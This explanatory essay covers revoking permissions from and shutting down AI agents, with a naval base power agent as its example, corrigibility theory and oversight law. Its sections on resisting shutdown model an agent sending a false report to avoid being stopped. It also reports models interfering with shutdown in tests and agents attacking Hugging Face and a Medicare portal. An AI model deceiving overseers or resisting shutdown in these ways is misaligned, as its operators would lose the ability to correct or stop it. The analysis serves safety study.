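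At the base, the installers would put a small forwarding program in front of the three barracks breakers. The maintenance agent can send commands to the forwarder but has no direct access to the breakers. The power agent holds a separate control that can only stop the forwarder. When the power agent uses it, the forwarder drops its connection to the breakers, so the maintenance agent's commands no longer reach them. If the maintenance agent has passed its access on to the testing agent, the testing agent is cut off too, because it was only given access to the forwarder. The maintenance agent could also have added its own forwarder and used it to cut off the testing agent while keeping its own access.

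Revoking access through an intermediary takes effect at once, but somebody has to install the intermediary before handing over access. Redell conceded that even the more refined design in the thesis made people decide early which permissions they might want back, and advised making a permission revocable whenever there was any doubt about the recipient. Redell also warned against reusing an old intermediary for something new. If the installers later connect the intermediary to the hospital breakers, every agent that once had access to the barracks breakers through it will be able to cut the hospital's power.

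A lease expires unless the issuer renews it, so the issuer can revoke the permission by not renewing. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* suggests making tokens that last about five minutes and having agents refresh them. The controller needs only a clock and a way to check that the token is genuine. If no updates arrive, an agent on a lease loses its permission, whereas an agent that isn't yet on a revocation list keeps it unless the controller refuses to rely on an old list.

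All these methods can leave earlier work running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists ways a token's effects can outlast it. An agent may have used the token to create a second one, start a long job, or approve the preparation for an operation whose final step no longer checks the token. If the agent ordered diesel at 11:59 and lost its authority at noon, and the supplier has accepted the order, the tanker will still come. The paper's protocol keeps a record of everything that followed from the original grant, and counts each item as open or unknown until there is evidence that it has ended. This would be more useful to the commander than a message that the credential is no longer valid, because the record would show the diesel order and someone could phone the supplier.

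Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may keep a copy of data after losing access to the original, and that a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Revocation also cannot take back information the agent has already reported to its principal.

### When the safety evidence stops applying

These methods depend on somebody deciding to revoke a permission or not to renew it. In 2026 Shajari proposed that permissions also lapse when the safety evidence behind them stops applying, even if nobody has changed the agent or its orders.

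Under the proposal, evidence such as a test report is valid if it is genuine and in date, and applicable if present conditions match the assumptions of the test. Only evidence that is both valid and applicable can support a claim about the agent, such as "it sheds load without overloading the generators". A written policy then turns the supported claims into limits on what the agent may do, and these limits can never exceed a ceiling set by the principal.

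Suppose the testers tried the base's agent with four identical generators, and a contractor has since replaced one with a model that takes longer to start. The test report is still genuine, but it no longer describes this base. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent could lose its permission to switch generators and only be allowed to recommend changes to the duty engineer. If it passed new tests, it would get the permission back.

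The scheme gives each version of the agent's limits a number, called an authority epoch, to catch orders still waiting in a queue when the limits shrink. An order approved in epoch 41 fails the final check once epoch 42 has begun, and needs a new approval.

Shajari tested this only in a simulation of trading, and the scheme can respond only to changes it detects. If nobody recorded that the tests assumed identical generators, the new one will go unnoticed. Emergencies are also when conditions are most likely to differ from those in the tests. After an explosion in the generator hall, an agent could lose its permissions because no test covered explosions. That may be right, but only if somebody else is ready to take over, so a policy that withdraws permissions should name that person.

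### How many actions get through

Suppose an attacker takes over the base's agent and has it carry out 20 actions a minute. The duty engineer needs 4 minutes to notice and 3 more to decide to revoke. In the worst case, the agent renewed its credential just before the decision and can use it for its full life. With *v* actions a minute, detection time *d*, decision time *c* and credential life *L*, the number of actions that get through is at most

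*v* × (*d* + *c* + *L*).

A 10-minute credential therefore allows up to 20 × (4 + 3 + 10) = 340 actions, and a 1-minute credential allows up to 20 × (4 + 3 + 1) = 160. The agent takes 140 of those 160 actions before anyone has made a decision. Checking for revocations every 5 seconds, as the broker did, would reduce the total only to about 142, while noticing the attack 2 minutes sooner would prevent 40 actions.

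The easiest improvement may be to suspend the agent first and decide afterwards. If an alarm automatically stops renewals, the 3 minutes of deliberation no longer add to the time the agent can act, and a 1-minute credential allows at most 20 × (4 + 1) = 100 actions. The engineer can restore the agent if the alarm was false. A false alarm would do more harm during a power cut, so the base would need a relay that sheds load while the agent is suspended.

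These figures also assume that the agent keeps to its usual pace. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) recommends limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. If the agent speeds up to 200 actions a minute, a 1-minute credential allows 200 actions after the decision, while a 20-use credential allows 20 at any speed. But the limit applies to each credential separately, so five helpers with 20 uses each could take 100 actions. The limit also does little in the 7 minutes before the decision unless the issuer restricts how often the agent can renew its credential.

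Like the permission budget, the count doesn't measure harm. The first of the 160 actions could put the hospital on battery power, so the agent's permissions have to be narrow enough that any harm it does in the first few minutes is survivable.

Detection within 4 minutes is also optimistic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then the attack had been over for a week, so revoking the agents' credentials could only prevent another attack. At the base agent's pace, the nine days from 11 to 20 July would allow about 259,000 actions, and using a 1-minute credential instead of a 10-minute one would change the total by 180 actions.

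An AI agent opened files in an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates do not show when the people running the agent noticed, or whether it still had access in September. But the government had no chance to revoke anything in the twelve weeks before it heard of the intrusion.

### When the link fails

Very short leases would still be worth having if they cost nothing, but they make the agent depend on its connection to the issuer. Suppose the server that renews the agent's lease is at a distant headquarters and reaches the base by radio. The link sometimes fails, for 2 minutes on average. If the lengths of these outages follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones rare, the chance that an outage lasts longer than *L* minutes is

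e^(−*L*/2).

An agent with a full lease when the link fails will lose its permissions if the outage outlasts the lease.

| Lease | Most actions that get through | Outages that stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 160 | 61% |
| 4 minutes | 220 | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 340 | 0.7% |

If the link fails ten times a month, a 1-minute lease stops the agent about six times a month, and a 10-minute lease stops it about once in 15 months. The longer lease allows 180 more actions in an attack. I expect most commanders would accept that tradeoff for an agent that sheds load to keep a hospital supplied, especially if faster detection could prevent some of those extra actions.

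Real outages vary widely in length. A storm may interrupt a radio link for seconds, while a severed cable can take days to repair, which is longer than a lease of a few minutes can cover. The figures also apply only if the agent has a full lease when the link fails, so it should renew well before its lease runs out.

Average outage lengths are no guide when an enemy is jamming the link, because the enemy chooses how long the outage lasts. If the agent has a 10-minute lease, the enemy can switch it off by jamming the link for 11 minutes. If it has no lease and an attacker has taken it over, the attacker can keep it running by jamming the commander's cancellation. A longer lease makes the first attack harder, but it also lets an attacker keep a captured agent running for longer.

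One solution is to renew the lease from somewhere closer to the equipment. The duty engineer could renew it from the control room with a physical key, over a short cable that a radio jammer cannot interrupt. The commander would have to give the engineer that authority in advance, and could not overrule the engineer until the link came back.

Whether to stop or carry on can also depend on the permission. Fuel orders can stop at once, because a full tank lasts 72 hours and a delivery takes 24, which leaves two days to restore the link. The advance authority to take power from the radar should probably lapse quickly too, since the commander may have cancelled it and the engineer can still make the decision. Permission to shed load in the barracks should last much longer, because if it lapses during a power cut and demand rises, the generators will trip unless a relay sheds the load instead.

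Armed systems need the same separation. A drone that loses contact could lose its permission to fire after a minute but keep its permission to navigate, so it can fly home. If a ship's missile defences held fire whenever they lost contact, that would encourage an enemy to jam the link and then attack. Directive 3000.09 leaves designers and reviewers to decide what a supervised weapon does when it loses contact. Eisenhower's instructions went furthest in allowing action without contact, since losing contact was one of the conditions that gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons.

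Carrying on is also dangerous, because an order to stop may not get through. If the missile defences have a 30-minute lease and the two sides agree a ceasefire just after the link fails, the system can keep firing at aircraft for half an hour under orders its government has withdrawn.

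## Shutdown and the safe state

If the crew of those missile defences hears about the ceasefire on an ordinary radio, it can switch the system off without waiting for the lease to run out. Shutdown stops a system from operating, while revocation withdraws its permissions, and either can happen without the other.

Suppose the commander of the naval base revokes the power agent's permissions over breakers, generators and fuel. The agent is still running, so it can still write to the duty engineer that a hospital line needs opening and instruct helper agents whose permissions come from someone else.

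Now suppose the engineer turns off the agent's computer instead of revoking its permissions. The agent sends no more messages, but its credential still works until it expires, so a thief with a usable copy can keep using it. The helpers keep working, the tanker the agent ordered is still on the road, and every breaker stays where the agent left it. If somebody restarts the computer, the agent gets all its permissions back. An engineer who suspects an attack should therefore both revoke the agent's permissions and turn off its computer.

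### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers have long had to decide how a dangerous machine should stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | power to the motors goes off at once | off |
| 1 | the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | off |
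| 2 | the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | on |

A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, but a heavy machine can keep moving for a while without it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has coasted to a halt. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine before the power is cut. One ABB robot controller cuts it after about a second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of its manual. But the controls have to work during that second, and a fault in them may be the reason for stopping.

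The motor maker JVL explains in a manual that an emergency stop must override every other function and must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 is for changing between operating modes, and wenglor's *Stop Category* says it may not be used to stop a machine when there is danger.

The categories do not transfer directly to the base, because the engineer wants to avoid cutting power to the equipment. A shutdown must instead end the agent's control over the equipment. Category 1 suits this best. The agent finishes any switching it has begun, puts the base into a condition that needs no further decisions, and then loses its connection to the breakers. After a set time, such as 30 seconds, the breaker controllers reject its commands whether or not it has finished. If the engineer thinks an attacker controls the agent, the controllers should reject its commands at once,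 and a simple separate program should carry out the remaining steps.

A drone with rotors falls if its motors lose power, and it can hover, the equivalent of category 2, only until its battery runs out. Category 1 is again the better choice for the flight. The drone lands somewhere clear or returns to base, then turns off its motors. Any weapon it carries should lose power immediately (category 0), since stopping a weapon abruptly does no harm. Category 0 also makes sense for the motors if the drone is heading for an airliner and no longer responds to commands. The drone will then fall on whatever is below, which is why test ranges keep people out from under such flights.

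An air-defence battery needs different stops for different parts. The launchers should stop under category 0, so that no more missiles leave. The radar and the radio link should stay on, because the crew needs to see what is approaching and may still be able to order a missile in flight to destroy itself. Leaving the radar on resembles a category 2 stop, but the launchers, which pose the immediate danger, have no power.

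### A safe state for the base

A safe state is the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. For a factory saw, this is usually a stationary blade, but for the missile battery it depends on what is approaching. Holding fire was the safe state when the Tornado was returning to base in 2003, but during a real missile attack it leaves the people below undefended. Sahoo's framework restricts drones in stages and ends with a fixed safe behaviour, which somebody has to choose beforehand for each situation.

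The base can operate without its agent while the public grid is working. In an outage, the safe state has to work even at peak demand, because nobody is adjusting anything. The hospital and the radar draw 2 MW, and each closed barracks breaker can add as much as 0.125 MW.

| Barracks breakers open | Highest possible demand | Generators required |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 MW | 4 |
| 16 | 3 MW | 3 |
| 24 | 2 MW | 2 |

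With eight breakers open and all four generators running, the base cannot overload its supply, but the failure of one generator would trip the rest. With 16 open, the base can lose a generator and still supply the hospital and the radar, although two thirds of the barracks have no power. The engineer might accept eight for a ten-minute restart but want 16 if nobody will be watching overnight.

Neither condition is safe indefinitely. The same buildings stay without power because nobody is rotating the cuts, and somebody has to order fuel within two days.

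### Why an agent might resist

These arrangements assume that the agent does nothing to prevent the stop. Suppose its work is worth 4 if the engineer stops it at noon and 10 if it runs until evening, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value is 7. The agent could also send the engineer a reassuring but false report, which would lower the value of its work by 1 in either case but reduce the chance of a stop to 10%. The expected value is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. An agent that cares only about this value will send the false report, even if it has no fear of being switched off, because it can advance its goal better by running.

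Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable agent a reason of this kind. In tests since 2025, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. But Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this is weak evidence about situations in which carrying on would be catastrophic.

### The off-switch game

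Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an agent has an incentive to keep its off switch working. In their model, a robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose generator 2 has stopped during an outage because of a high oil temperature reading, and the agent is considering restarting it. The sensor is wrong with probability 0.8, in which case a restart is worth +10 because it restores power to the barracks. The oil is hot with probability 0.2, in which case a restart is worth −30 because it wrecks the engine. The engineer can go and check which is true.

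- Restarting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an engineer who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is better by 6, which is the expected loss the engineer prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

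Real engineers make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever way the truth lies, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−30) = 8 − 14*e*.

This exceeds 2 only while *e* is below 3/7 (about 43%). The limit depends heavily on the agent's confidence. If the agent is 99% sure that the sensor is wrong, deferring is better only while the engineer errs less than 3% of the time. If it is certain, it can gain nothing by deferring. An overconfident agent will therefore see little reason to leave its switch alone, even when it is mistaken.

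Wrong approvals and wrong refusals also reduce the value of deferring by different amounts. If the engineer wrongly refuses with probability *f* and wrongly approves with probability *m*, deferring is worth 8(1 − *f*) − 6*m*. An engineer who approves everything has *f* = 0 and *m* = 1, so deferring is worth 2, the same as the agent gets without asking. If the engineer refuses everything, deferring is worth 0.

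Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, rather than one with a fixed error rate. This person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where e is the mathematical constant and a larger β means more random choices. With β at 10, the engineer would wrongly block the good restart 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 5% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 5.6. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the earlier paper's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

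Some people should not be able to switch an automated system off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. An agent that follows this reasoning will look for cases in which its own supervisor is similarly unfit to shut it down, and it may be wrong about which cases those are.

The game also assumes that waiting does no harm and that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide. The person also doesn't always know more than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side private information. In that game, more information can make the AI defer either more or less, and the direction is hard to predict.

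If designers try to avoid these difficulties by making the agent less confident than the evidence warrants, it will keep asking about things it could have settled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from.

Soares and colleagues raise the more basic objection that uncertainty helps only if the designers have correctly specified what would resolve it. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, without being told what produces it. The agent studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. When its designers object and try to switch it off, it resists, because their objection does not change what it has learned about satisfaction. The game assumes that the robot is trying to satisfy the right person in the right sense, and getting a real agent to do that is much of the original problem.

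### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them in a warehouse. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes fetched.

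Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does can depend on one line of its learning rule. Suppose one action leads to a situation where the agent's best next step is worth 10, but people interrupt it there half the time and force a step worth 0. Another action is worth 7.

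A method called Q-learning values the first action by the best next step available, which is worth 10, so the agent still chooses that action. Another, Sarsa, uses the step that actually followed, which is worth 5 on average, so the agent learns to choose the alternative and avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible by having it learn, after an interruption, from the step it would otherwise have chosen.

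The proof requires that the agent can reach every situation from every other, and that interruptions leave it enough freedom to explore. It also assumes that the designers have given the agent the correct reward, so the result does not help with an agent that has the wrong goal. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a table of values, can have the same property. Much of the reinforcement learning used on language models works this way.

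An agent that ignores future interruptions will not prepare for them. If the engineer plans to stop the base's agent at 2:00 a.m. for maintenance, the agent should not start exchanging generators at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that planned stops may require a completely different solution.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to do more than tolerate a shutdown switch. It must accept or assist correction, not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repair its safety measures or report that they are broken, and ensure that any agent it creates can also be stopped.

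Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious approach, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, can give the agent a reason to influence whether people press it. If the reward is too small, the agent will use resources to keep people from pressing the button. If the reward is too large, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

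A technique called utility indifference tries to compensate the agent for being stopped with exactly enough to make the stop worth as much as it would have expected from carrying on. In the example of the false report, honest work is then worth 10 whether or not the engineer stops the agent, and sending the report is worth 9 either way, so the agent has no reason to lie.

The compensation also removes the agent's reason to keep the shutdown working. Suppose the agent creates helpers to order fuel and could, with slight effort, make them stop when it stops. It will not make the effort, because the compensation offsets whatever it would lose if the helpers kept running after a shutdown.

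Indifference also gives an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown after a bad outcome. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads. Because the agent values being shut down at the utility it expects when nobody shuts it down, it now values the whole gamble at 10. An agent that cannot reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people press it.

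None of the schemes they examine meets all their conditions. They add that even the instruction to shut down is hard to define once an agent has many activities under way. If it is putting up a building, stopping the heavy machinery immediately may endanger people nearby, while dismantling the half-built structure would keep part of the agent running for days. At the base, the safe state defines what shutdown means for the electricity, but someone still has to define it for the fuel orders and the helpers.

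Obedience alone would also be a poor goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, and describes building a corrigible agent that isn't submissive as an unsolved problem. It matters who may order a stop, because an attacker could easily darken the barracks if the agent stopped for anybody.

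### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements. An agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions often break the second requirement, even when they must give something up to do so. One theorem concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about results but not, in itself, about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers what will happen with the button pressed. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

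Thorstad accepts Thornley's theorem but doubts that it describes the dangerous case, because it doesn't cover an agent that has been asked to stop. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and that an agent that cares at all about what people want will take it into account. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of arguing directly from Thornley's proof to catastrophe. It is less reassuring for a duty engineer, who may be stopping the agent because an attacker has changed what it cares about.

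Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving an agent preferences only between possible runs of the same length. The agent would prefer good work to bad work whether it ran until noon or until evening, but would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping in the evening. He shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent weighs its options without regard to how they change the likely length of its run. The false report leaves it 1 worse off whichever time it stops, so it does not send it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly proposes making preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown independent of each other.

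Thorstad objects to what agents give up under this principle. He describes small agents that Cullen and colleagues trained on it to collect coins on a grid. In his example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The trained agents choose at random between the short and long games, and would do so however many coins the long game offered.

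At the base, such an agent might not protect its own computer from an overheating server room, even though the commander would want it to. The engineers could install the cooling themselves, which seems a small burden. A larger problem is that the proposal depends on training working as intended. Nobody has shown that a large language model trained this way would remain indifferent in a real blackout, or after an attacker has altered its instructions.

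None of this theory replaces a switch that the agent cannot reach. Soares and colleagues warn that a sufficiently clever agent may find ways around such barriers, and they call it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't. Their warning is a good reason to work on the agent's motives too. But for a base that has to run tonight, a separate switch that cuts the agent's connection to the breakers is easier to inspect than those motives.

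### When nobody dares to use the switch

Operators may leave a working shutdown switch unused because stopping the system would do too much harm. Training a crew to run the system by hand reduces that harm, so the engineer can justify a shutdown on much weaker suspicion of a fault. Suppose a faulty agent would do 100 units of harm if it carried on. If stopping it would do 50 units of harm because nobody is ready to take over, the engineer should stop it only when a fault is more than 50% likely. If a trained crew would reduce the harm of stopping to 5 units, that threshold falls to 5%.

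Automation erodes that practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that operators who only watch a machine lose the skill to replace it, and that they have to take over when something unusual is happening. If the agent has shed load in every outage for two years, the engineer may never have done it. Suppose opening a breaker by hand takes two minutes, including the walk. If the generators have tripped, the engineer has to open eight breakers before restarting them, which takes 16 minutes. The hospital's batteries last ten minutes, so they would run out before the generators could be restarted.

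The best-known case of people taking manual control of a power grid followed a cyberattack that did not involve AI. On 23 December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. The companies sent crews to close them by hand and restored power within about six hours. A US government team that later visited Ukraine reported that the companies were still working under constraints after the power was back.

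This worked because the breakers could still be operated by hand and the companies had crews who knew how. A utility that has replaced its manual controls or dismissed those crews has less reason to trust its off switch. The engineer at the base also has ten minutes rather than six hours, and must balance supply and demand, which other people were doing while Ukraine's crews reconnected customers.

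The base can find out whether it would manage by holding a drill. Pressing the button and seeing the agent's screen go blank tests very little. The drill should measure:

- how long the agent's commands keep reaching equipment after the order to stop
- which helpers, scheduled jobs and fuel orders carry on, and who stops them
- whether the breakers and generators end up in the planned safe state
- how long the ordinary night shift needs to take over, and how many hours it can continue
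- how long people hesitate between the first warning and the decision to stop
- how long it takes to restart the agent without restoring whatever was wrong with it

The base has to restore the hospital's power within the 10 minutes that the hospital's batteries last. If the fault puts the hospital on batteries at the start, and the engineer needs 4 minutes to notice and 3 to decide, 3 minutes are left to restore power. Opening eight breakers by hand takes one person 16 minutes and would take two people 8, so the base fails the drill. The commander would have to install one switch that opens all eight together, or a relay that does it automatically, and then repeat the drill. The hospital should know about the drill in advance and have nobody in surgery, but the engineer should not know what fault to expect.

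### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, water and gas. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

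A button that merely cut power to the agent's computer might not satisfy that last phrase. The Act leaves the safe state to be worked out for each system, and Article 14 does not require anyone to practise reaching it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a drill would be good evidence of that competence.

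These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date for listed uses such as electricity supply moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products that already have their own safety rules moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the naval base were in the EU, Article 14 would probably not require its agent to have a stop button, even though a hospital depends on the agent. The exclusion would no longer apply if the agent also balanced the supply of the town outside the gates.

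## Who may switch a system off

The commander of the naval base has to decide who may press the stop button, whether or not the law requires one. The duty engineer is the obvious choice because they are in the control room, but others might have a reason to stop the agent that the engineer doesn't know about. A court might find that the agent is doing something illegal, or the company that supplied it might discover a fault in every copy it has sold.

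| Possible holder | What the holder can know | How fast the holder can act |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | meters, alarms and the agent's latest actions | seconds to minutes |
| Commander | the mission and the threats to it | minutes, if reachable |
| Head of government | intelligence and diplomacy, but little about any one system | minutes to decide, up to months to carry out |
| Legislature | what officials and witnesses tell it | hours at best, usually months |
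| Court | the evidence that the parties submit | weeks for an interim order, months for a final one |
| Vendor | how the model behaves in tests and at other customers | at once if it runs the model itself, otherwise not at all |

A leader's order to stop using a system takes effect only as fast as its users can manage without it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, suspended the models immediately, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, whose contractors had built Claude into their products, had six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

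Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the California court ruled provisionally in its favor 17 days later. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused an interim order after 30 days and gave its judgment after 200, according to the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When it refused the order, the court was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". Courts may therefore be reluctant to intervene when the stakes are highest.

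Legislatures occasionally act much faster. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and the National Assembly voted to end it about two and a half hours later, with soldiers in the building. The constitution obliges the president to comply with such a vote. Without such a rule, a legislature has to pass a law or withhold money, and neither can stop a system the same night.

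### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 and set a rule for vendors. AI systems for defence and intelligence must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of a system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

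The grammar leaves it unclear whether approval matters for disabling, degrading and modifying, or only for modifying. The White House's own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies it to all three. On that reading, a vendor could hold a switch that it may use only with the government's consent.

The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results, and to "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action presumably includes a shutdown, but the definition mentions neither shutdown nor a safe state, and does not specify who must be able to act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the standard as requiring, among other things, that people be able to cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong, and adds that a standard's value depends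 on how well it can be verified.

Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. A large language model's behavior is shaped mostly in training, which the vendor usually does. The government therefore needs vendors to shape the systems but must also keep them from making changes without approval.

Agencies may enforce the rule on vendors "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can take away a vendor's authority to switch a system off, but if the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor still has the permission to do it. Removing that permission requires running the model on computers the vendor cannot access.

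Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. One refusal would presumably not be a pattern. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year if national security requires the relationship, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

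These rules restrict companies and adversaries, and leave responsibility for lawful use with commanders and agency heads, who all answer to the president. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the layers of review before deployment. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), complains that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

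### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the California order, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the models.

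In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not constrain the armed forces beyond what the law requires. Its spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the armed forces should do.

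On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, warned in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it has no "kill switch" and cannot see or control its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon can test before use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the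 government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

Michael had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. One of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two restrictions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

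The courts reached different results, mainly because the two laws define the risk differently. The law before the California court concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the court held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good, but Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented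 because she read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, which would not include a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

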